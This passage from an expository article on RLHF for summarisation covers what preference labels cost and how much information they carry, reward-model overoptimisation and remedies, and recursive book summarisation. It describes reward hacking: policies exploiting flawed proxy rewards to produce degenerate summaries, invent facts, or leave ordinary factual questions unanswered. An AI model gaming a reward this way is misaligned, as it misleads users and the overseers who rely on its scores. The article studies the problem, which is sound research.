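Under these assumptions, 0.16 bits is an upper limit. A label carries less information if the reward model can already predict the answer, or if the label partly repeats those on similar pairs. The limit also assumes that all labels are equally reliable, and it would be higher if some were known to be more reliable than others. Suppose half the labels were right 95% of the time and half only 51%, and the researchers knew which were which. The average accuracy would still be 73%, but the average information would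 be 0.36 bits, almost all of it from the more reliable half. The figure also depends on what counts as the right answer. Labelers find the hidden right answers in the voting model 83% of the time, so a label measured against those answers carries about a third of a bit.

The same formula shows why a team with a fixed budget might avoid voting. At 72% accuracy, a label provides 0.14 bits of information, so labelling three different pairs once each provides 0.43 bits. Labelling one pair three times and taking the majority vote, which is right 77% of the time, provides 0.22 bits. Voting is better when a particular answer has to be right, as in a test set, but in training it wastes about half the information the labels could have provided.

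The weak labels that the team kept carry little information, but the team had already paid for them. A label that is right 65% of the time carries only 0.07 bits, about a sixth as much as one that is right 85% of the time.

### What people charge and what models charge

The price per comparison in published estimates varies more than a hundredfold, partly because the estimates cover different work.

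Lee and colleagues based their cost estimate on 2023 list prices. Google Cloud then charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words for human text classification, an average of about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post and two summaries came to 304 words, which gives $0.67 per comparison. The estimate covers reading, but not training labelers or writing the interpretations that OpenAI asked for.

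Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's prices to estimate the cost of having a language model judge the same comparison. The prompt took 830 tokens at $0.03 per thousand, and the model's explanation of its choice took 61 tokens at $0.06 per thousand. They doubled the result because the model judges each pair twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, to offset its tendency to favour one position. The total was just under $0.06, less than a tenth of the human price.

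Banerjee and colleagues estimated that collecting such data again would plausibly cost $1.30 per human comparison, counting only labor, and applied this figure to the Reddit summaries and other datasets. They took it from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke language models into harmful answers. That project paid its workers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or $1.33 to $1.54 each.

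Their machine-made comparisons cost $0.0194 each, which covered writing an imitation Reddit post and two summaries, then judging the summaries 32 times. An open model with 8 billion parameters did the writing for $12.64 across about 110,000 pairs, and a larger open model, Qwen-3-32B, did the judging for $2,112. A single judgment therefore cost about $0.0006. One pass of GPT-4 cost nearly 50 times as much in 2023, even though it wrote 61 tokens per judgment and Qwen-3-32B wrote about 680.

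Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, and the price of one from a model such as GPT-4o at less than $0.01. The table applies each price to OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons as an illustration, not a reconstruction of what OpenAI spent.

| Estimate | Judge | Price per comparison | 64,832 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | Person | $0.67 | $43,000 |
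| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | GPT-4, two passes | $0.06 | $3,900 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Person | $1.30 | $84,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Open model, 32 votes, including the text | $0.0194 | $1,300 |
| Lambert, 2026 | Person | $1 to over $10 | $65,000 to over $650,000 |
| Lambert, 2026 | Language model | Under $0.01 | Under $650 |

Shorter texts are cheaper to judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labeling of TikTok comments cost $0.083 per comment at £9 an hour, while GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. But a model is not always so much cheaper. For identifying opinions about particular features of a product or service, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a crowdworking cost of £0.41 per example, with three people labeling each. It estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive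 commercial model, would cost about $0.36 per example at 10,000 tokens each, against at most $0.0025 for a model on the researchers' own machines.

### Experts and contracts

The price of human rankings has risen partly because developers now want judgments that few people can make. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. Judges of science questions needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed experience as software engineers. At one or two dollars per judgment, each pair would cost $3 to $10, which may explain the upper end of Lambert's range.

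Hourly rates for specialists are higher still. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates for AI training work, with a typical range of $35 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. If a comparison takes five minutes, it costs about $4 at the median rate and $33 at the attorneys' rate.

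Advertised rates are only a rough guide to what a ranking costs. Many of these jobs involve writing or other work instead of comparing answers, and the company that hires the expert also has to cover its own costs and profit. Rates for similar work also differ widely between companies. In early December, median offers to US residents in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

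A developer that buys rankings from such a company usually signs a contract for a whole programme of work. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early weeks to settle what the labels should look like, and the buyer can expect to discard more of those batches than of later ones. If a fifth of the labels are unusable, a nominal price of $1 per label becomes $1.25 per usable label.

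Delay can waste money too. The best comparisons for training are between answers from the current model or a close relative, so labels lose some of their value as the model changes. But vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, and a team can't always postpone a delivery when its new model isn't ready. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model. This is one reason many newcomers to the method skip human rankings, while large AI companies regard their own as a competitive advantage.

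### What a bigger dataset buys

To measure how much additional labels helped, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

When every doubling of the comparisons brings the same gain, each gain costs twice as much as the last. At $0.67 per label, going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 costs about $5,400, while going from 256,000 to 512,000 would cost $172,000 for the same 1.1 points. Going from OpenAI's 64,000 comparisons to 512,000 would take three doublings, or 448,000 more labels, and cost about $300,000. It would add 3.3 points if the trend held that far, which nobody tested in this experiment. Even at 2.8 minutes per comparison, the labelling would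 take nearly 21,000 hours, or roughly a year for ten people working full-time.

For the reward models that agreed with labelers about 70% of the time, this would raise agreement to about 73%. It could rise further, even though labelers agree with one another only 72% of the time. In the voting model above, a reward model that always picked the right answer would match a single labeler's choice 83% of the time.

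A larger reward model looks like a better purchase than more labels. Doubling its size gains 1.8 points, about as much as 1.6 doublings of the data, which would mean roughly tripling the number of comparisons. Starting from 64,000, that is another 135,000 labels, or $90,000. These figures somewhat favor the larger model, because a team pays for each label only once, while a larger model costs more to run every time it scores a summary, and it scores a million of them in each training run. But computing gets cheaper over time, and Lambert notes that the cost of human labor stays roughly constant.

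### More labels or more careful ones

The trend of 1.1 points per doubling comes from labels that OpenAI collected with unusual care. Adding cheaper labels may bring no gain. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference pairs, mostly judgments of chatbot answers, and found that adding another 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their initial model.

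The team also tested how much careful annotation helped. The same annotators checked three similar groups of existing pairs, each under different conditions, and the team measured how much each group improved a reward model that had averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had to work with | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
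| Also notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full protocol required annotators to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, but the final judgment had to be their own. The first gain may be chance, since the team found that the three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The third gain is too large to explain that way. The paper doesn't report how much longer the careful judgments took, so we can't tell which approach gives more for the same money. A short summary of a Reddit post also gives annotators less to look up than a chatbot's answer about science or code. Still, the result supports OpenAI's decision to spend time on each labeler instead of just buying more labels.

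Buying too few comparisons can make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues used increasing numbers of OpenAI's comparisons to train three recent open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred summaries and then trained on the comparisons with DPO. A language model judged the resulting summaries against the preferred ones in a test set. One of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarise fairly well and won 41% of the time before this training. After training on 230 comparisons, worth $300 at the paper's price, it won only 20%. It needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to recover its starting win rate, and reached 53% with 12,000. Their explanation is that a little training damages the model's existing ability before there is enough data to improve it.

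Models trained on machine-made comparisons did better than those trained on human ones at every budget the team compared. For $100, the team could buy 76 human comparisons or more than 5,000 machine-made ones. However, the two datasets differed in their summaries as well as in who judged them. The human data taught the new models to imitate summaries written by Reddit users and the models of 2020, whereas the machine-made data came from a much more recent model. A fairer test of the labels would have had people and machines judge the same summaries.

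More accurate reward models also don't always train better summarisers. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from the same language model, using a brief prompt to produce one set of labels and a detailed prompt to produce the other. On held-out human comparisons, the brief-prompt reward model was right 77.9% of the time and the detailed-prompt one 74.2%. Yet people preferred the summaries of the policy trained against the detailed-prompt reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The 3.7-point difference in accuracy was slightly larger than the 3.3 points that $300,000 might buy.

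## How does the reward model limit the summariser?

During reinforcement learning, the reward model gives each summary a single score, and no person reads the summaries. Human judgment reaches the policy only through these scores, which for OpenAI's final runs came from a model trained on 64,832 human comparisons. If the reward model scores some kind of summary too highly, training makes that kind more common. Further training can't correct the mistake because it relies on the same scores.

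### How selection picks out errors

Suppose the true quality of a model's summaries of one post follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread. This reward model would pick the better of two random summaries 75% of the time, roughly as often as real reward models do.

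A summary can earn a high score by being good or by having a lucky error. Here the two sources contribute equally on average. The best-scoring of 64 summaries would have an average score of about 3.3, of which half would be quality and half error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent bell curves centred on zero:

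$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

Under this rule, the reward model overestimates the quality of the chosen summaries, but choosing from more candidates never makes the summaries worse. Quality falls only if some errors are much larger than the bell curve would produce. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains an oddity that makes the reward model score it at 10, although its true quality is −2. The table shows what best-of-N would then choose.

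| Summaries sampled | Average score, ordinary errors only | Average quality, ordinary errors only | Average quality, with the oddity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| 512 | 4.3 | 2.15 | 0.49 |
| 2,048 | 4.9 | 2.43 | −1.43 |

The oddity hardly matters with four samples because it turns up in only 0.4% of draws, but with 2,048 samples it turns up in 87% of draws and is chosen whenever it does. A set of 1,000 comparisons would contain only about two such summaries, too few for the reward model to learn much from. Reinforcement learning can also make far rarer text common, including text that labelers have never seen.

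### What happened when OpenAI pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model with a range of KL penalties, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. As the penalty weakened, labelers at first preferred the policies' summaries more often. Then the summaries got worse, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

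The paper includes eight summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the supervised model. For a summary at the 48-token limit, that is 5.2 nats per token, so the policy typically made each token about 180 times as probable as the supervised model did. The summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", a run of three question marks, a misspelling of "thought" and the word "dumbass". Most end with a plea such as "pls halp", which recalls the smaller reward model's tendency to favour summaries that ask for advice.

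The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. However, some details are wrong. In one reference summary, a girlfriend is secretive online, but in the policy's version she is "obsessively snooping".

### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgments are too expensive to use for mapping this curve in detail. Measuring one win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, or roughly $1,700 at $0.67 each, and a study of reward models of many sizes needs hundreds of these measurements.

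Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labelers with a gold reward model, the 6B reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. On 90,000 of these labelled pairs, they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

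Two formulas fitted the results, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$\text{gain}_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{gain}_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The gain is the rise in the gold score. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the answers improve at first, and *b* sets how soon the improvement reverses. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

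For best-of-N, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where it equals *a*²/4*b*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats, which requires sampling about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at 25 nats. If a better reward model halved *b*, the peak gain would double to 2.5 but occur at 25 nats, which best-of-N could reach only with about 200 billion samples.

The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The proxies' own scores were harder to fit.

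Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. The paper lists the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But its pick from 30,000 samples, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55, the highest in the list.

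### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size of reward model while *b* fell smoothly as the models grew, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the reversal.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons again helped much less than adding new ones. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss down to 0.686. Four passes over the same data reached only 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655.

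The researchers compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and were surprised that the larger one did not overoptimise sooner. It gained less, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The result on the KL penalty matters most for the method that OpenAI used on summaries. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only had the effect of ending training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more generally, a well-chosen penalty can stop a policy near its highest gold score but can't raise that score, and finding the right penalty still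 requires people, or some other trusted judge, to evaluate the results.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A feature that correlates with quality in ordinary answers, such as length, may not do so in extreme ones. This explanation fits the strange summaries of 2020 better than the bell-curve model, which never predicts a fall.

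A gold model makes this research affordable, but the experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the labels and what people want. The second gap caused most of the trouble in the 2019 summarisation experiments, because labelers rewarded copying. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that reward models may make similar errors, in which case comparing proxies with the gold model would miss some of the proxies' mistakes.

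### Recent models, same accuracy, different faults

More recent models still overoptimise. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained open Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer chat prompts. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models jointly served as the gold standard. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, that share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600.

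The gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing, which the team attributes to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a much weaker penalty, the gold score fell after its peak, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Both findings are consistent with the penalty working by stopping the policy from moving further from the initial model.

The team also showed how much the outcome depends on the reward model. They chose a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that were equally accurate, each agreeing with the gold standard on 79.8% of held-out pairs. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it invented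 details in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Developers could not have predicted this difference from the accuracy figure they use to choose a reward model.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the amount of data affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that training allows, the attainable gain grows roughly as

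$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Each prompt makes a random fraction *p* of the pool relevant. The labelers compare *M* pairs, chosen without knowing the answers' quality, and the policy then has to choose a relevant answer. The paper proves that its average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

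$$s\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

The proof combines two separate ceilings. The first comes from the KL budget. The starting policy chooses without regard to quality, so its answers are average. A standard inequality limits how far a change in the policy can raise the average of any quantity. For a bell curve it gives, for every positive number *t*,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

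The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/*s*, where it equals *s*√(2*K*). This is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw at first.

The second ceiling comes from the data. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gives average quality. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best compared answer that is relevant to the prompt. At most about 2*pM* of the compared answers are relevant, and the best of *m* draws from a bell curve is on average no more than *s*√(2 log *m*) above the mean.

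The paper describes a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when the dataset and the KL budget are large. The labelers compare every pair in a group of about √(2*M*) answers, which reveals the group's full ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant answer. With 64,832 comparisons, the group would have 360 answers. If all of them were relevant to every prompt, the best would be about 2.9*s* above average, compared with a ceiling of 4.9*s*. Random labeling mistakes lower the gain but don't change the form of the law.

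In practice, the KL budget *K* should grow in line with log(*pM*). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful budget. At the size of OpenAI's dataset, the data ceiling stops rising with *K* at 11.8 nats if *p* is 1 and at 7.2 nats if *p* is 0.01. OpenAI's 6.7B policy ended at 14 nats, but this doesn't show that it was overoptimised, because *p* is unknown for summaries and PPO uses some KL divergence on changes that don't affect the score.

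Under this law, increasing the number of comparisons from 64,832 to 512,000 would raise the data ceiling by only 8% if *p* is 1 and by 14% if *p* is 0.01. The extra comparisons would cost about $300,000 at the lowest human price.

### Testing the law

In the simplified model, comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and the summaries of a new post are always new. The case for applying the law to real reward models therefore depends on experiments.

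Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-*N* and recorded the highest average gold score that any *N* achieved. The table shows how well four curves fitted the results for the smallest proxy, where an *R*² of 1 is a perfect fit.

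| Growth of the peak gain with *M* | *R*² |
|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The results firmly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. They distinguish less clearly between log *M* and √(log *M*), the top two rows. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log *M* only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. With the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better. When the team added random mistakes that changed about a third of the labels, the fits worsened slightly, to between 0.95 and 0.96, and log *M* fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy.

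The experiment used no human judges and trained no policies. It only selected or reweighted answers the starting model had already written, so the results don't cover policies that learn to write new kinds of text. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the datasets grew by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the measured benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. The advice about *K* concerns where the peak occurs, but the fits test only its height.

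The law also assumes a better reward model than anyone has. In the proof, the reward model treats answers that no one has compared as average, so optimising past the data ceiling neither helps nor harms. A real network may give an unfamiliar answer an extreme score, and reinforcement learning will find that answer. Researchers have seen a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model.

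### When the policy outgrows its labels

Comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, and OpenAI's dataset shows how large the mismatch could be. According to Stiennon and colleagues' appendix, the reward model in their overoptimisation test was trained on 47,145 comparisons. Only 2,599 of these (5.5%) included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy was just 1.8 nats from its supervised model. The test then used this reward model to train a policy that ended up 250 nats away.

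Before the final runs, the team added 17,687 comparisons, about two thirds of which included summaries from newer policies 3.8 to 19 nats away. The final 6.7B policy, at 14 nats, was within this range, though its summaries were not in the data.

The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs from the supervised model and 62.3% of pairs from the final policy. Labelers' agreement with one another fell by even more, probably because the summaries were closer in quality, so the reward model's drop is not necessarily a sign of stale labels. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy, so the test could miss a fault that all of a policy's summaries shared. The reward model could overrate that fault and still rank the summaries correctly against each other. Detecting it would require comparing the policy's summaries with other summaries.

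### New labels during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest policy's summaries and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that *a* and *b* stay the same throughout. Each stage contributes (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)), and the *k* stages together give

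$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

The new labels thus add *bd* log *k*. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69*bd*, and gaining another 0.69*bd* takes four stages in total. New labels help most when *b* is large, which is when the reward model fails quickly on unfamiliar text. They don't change *a*, so they don't reduce ordinary random errors in the scores.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was safest, although it limited how far the policy could improve. No method removed overoptimisation completely.

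Wang and colleagues used trusted judgments during training. They checked a random share of the policy's answers, replaced each checked answer's proxy score with its gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Raising the share of answers checked from 2% to 20%, while lowering the penalty to keep its expected value the same, improved the win rate by about four points.

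This would be expensive with human judges. The team's main training runs each produced 307,200 answers, and checking a fifth of one run's answers would take about 61,000 judgments, nearly as many as OpenAI's whole training set contains. The judges would also have to score single answers consistently instead of comparing two.

### Several reward models, or one that keeps changing

Developers can also try to get more out of the labels they already have. One way is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons, usually from different random starting weights. Developers can train the policy on the models' average score and lower that score when the models disagree, since disagreement suggests that the text is unlike the training data.

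In the bell-curve example, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the true quality of the best of 64 summaries from 1.66 to 2.10. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would rise only to 1.84. Correlation is a serious problem in practice because reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, according to earlier findings cited by Wang and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues could have formed an ensemble from the reward models they trained and discarded, without buying more labels, but all of its members would have had the same pretraining. In the title of a 2023 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

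*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model throughout training without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's internal state as well as the text. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new comparison. It then trains only a small added component and the scoring head, so it adds little computation.

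The team tested R2M on the Reddit summaries with a 2.8B Pythia policy, using GPT-4 to compare the results with the references.

| Training method | Win rate with RLOO | Win rate with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| Only the scoring head updated, without the policy's internal state | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| Internal state added, but the new component left untrained | 50.6% | 51.1% |
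| R2M | 81.6% | 81.0% |

The supervised model won 42.3% of the time, so R2M added about six points to a gain of 33. The second row shows the danger of training a reward model on its own outputs, which can reinforce its mistakes. R2M also trains the reward model on its own outputs, and the team attributes the better result to its use of the policy's internal state. In their chat experiments, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, which suggests that the updates did more than strengthen its existing preferences. However, only GPT-4 judged whether the summaries were better, with no human check.

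## What happens when a summary is too hard for people to judge?

A person has to know the source to judge a summary properly. Reading a Reddit post takes a few minutes, but *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book, and more than an hour after that to write a summary.

A labeler who has read a text can compare several pairs of its summaries. If the wage is *w*, the reading takes *R* hours, each judgment takes *J* hours and the labeler makes *k* of them, one comparison costs

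$$w\left(\frac{R}{k} + J\right)$$

Wu and colleagues estimated that a short passage of a book takes 2.5 minutes to read and each comparison of summaries takes another 1.5 minutes. With three comparisons per reading, each takes 2.3 minutes including its share of the reading, which costs $0.58 at an assumed $15 an hour. For a whole book, each comparison's share of the reading alone is four hours, or $60. At that rate, as many comparisons as OpenAI collected for Reddit posts would cost nearly $4 million. Making more comparisons per reading lowers the cost of each, but the extra comparisons all concern the same book.

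### Judging a book one step at a time

The OpenAI team avoided most of this reading by dividing the task. Software cut each book into passages, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. A model summarised each passage, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until one was left. The table shows a typical book, with the number of steps at level 2 inferred from the others.

| Level | What the model summarises | Length limit in tokens | Steps per book |
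|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 | 1 |

At each step the model also received earlier summaries from the same part of the process, to give it some idea of the story so far. One model did all the steps. The team trained versions of GPT-3 with 6 and 175 billion parameters, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

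Training used the same method as for Reddit posts, except that the labelers wrote the summaries for the model to imitate. They judged each of the model's summaries only against the text the model was given at that step. Above level 0, that text consisted of other summaries.

Cutting up a book saves judging time because people judge only a sample of the steps and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. One comparison for each of 200 passages, at four minutes apiece, would take about 13 hours, as long as reading the book. Policies trained only on the opening of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the step that combined them) still summarised whole books about as well as policies trained on every level.

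The team estimated that reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one step. Labelers had time for about 100,000 single-step summaries and comparisons. In the same hours, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

### How readers rated the results

Testing the method still required people to read books. The team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen in training. Two labelers read each one, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The reading took at least 960 hours, or $14,400 at $15 an hour.

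The readers gave just over 5% of the best 175B model's summaries a 6 and just over 15% a 5. On average, they rated summaries written by humans much higher. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the supervised model at 175 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6 billion.

The two readers of each book agreed nearly 80% of the time when comparing model-written summaries, more often than labelers had on short posts. The book summaries may have differed more in quality, which would make agreement easier. Still, people judged the summaries fairly consistently once they had read the book, so the main obstacle here was the cost of having them read it.

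The project also included a baseline that the 2020 work had lacked, a supervised model trained on summaries written by the same labelers who made the comparisons. The test used 6B models and passages from the openings of books. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a supervised model trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the policy clearly beat a supervised model trained on 20,000 written summaries. It also needed less labour, about 1,400 hours against 2,200, because writing a summary took 6.5 minutes including the reading, while a comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice. This is much better evidence for comparisons than the Reddit experiment offered, although it suggests that they help only once the model can already write reasonable summaries.

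### What gets lost on the way up

A detail from the book has to be kept through four rounds of summarising to appear in the final summary. If each round kept an important detail 90% of the time, about a third of such details would be missing at the end. Later rounds could not restore them because they work only from earlier summaries. Training did little to prevent this because it rewarded each round separately. The policy got no extra reward at level 0 for keeping a clue that mattered only 300 pages later.

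Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give mystery novels as an example. They also describe a love or resentment that builds through small signs. Each sign may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if the signs together form a main theme of the book.

Missing context can also turn a true statement into a false one. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeler at the next level, seeing only the summaries, would have had to rate a new summary as accurate even if it repeated this mistake.

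The readers rated whole-book summaries well below the summaries from any individual level. Many read like lists of events. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches her family as a ghost. In one summary, her friend Mo dies in the crash instead, then appears at a wedding at the end. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentions his presidency.

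Training on the upper levels was meant to help with this but proved difficult. Labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so poor summaries at the lower levels also made the labels at the upper levels less reliable. The last 175B model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why or rule out a bug.

The team would have preferred labelers and models to use the lower summaries as an aid and return to the book when needed, but the models' short context made this impractical. Later models can take in far more text. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested a version of this idea by giving the model source material when it combined summaries. The resulting summaries were generally more faithful to the source, though people checked the summaries of only one book.

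Book summaries can still contain errors and omissions when models work from larger pieces of text. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), readers checked 3,158 claims in summaries of 26 recent novels, all made by merging summaries of parts. They marked 78% of the claims as faithful for both GPT-4, which worked from pieces of 2,048 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo, which worked from pieces of up to 100,000. Claude 3 Opus, with pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, reached 91%. The models differ in other ways, so these results can't isolate the effect of piece size. All five models studied often left out key events, details and themes.

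Kim and colleagues kept costs down by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. Even with the reading done, checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. To refute half of the false claims, the checkers had to reason indirectly, for example by working out from several scenes that two characters were not really in conflict.

### Flaws that readers miss

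People can also read the whole source and still approve a bad summary. A summary normally counts as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply that rule when they give one verdict on a whole summary. Five language models judged each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already judged as a whole. In two collections, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the lowest one for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. People seem to have accepted many summaries because most of the sentences were right.

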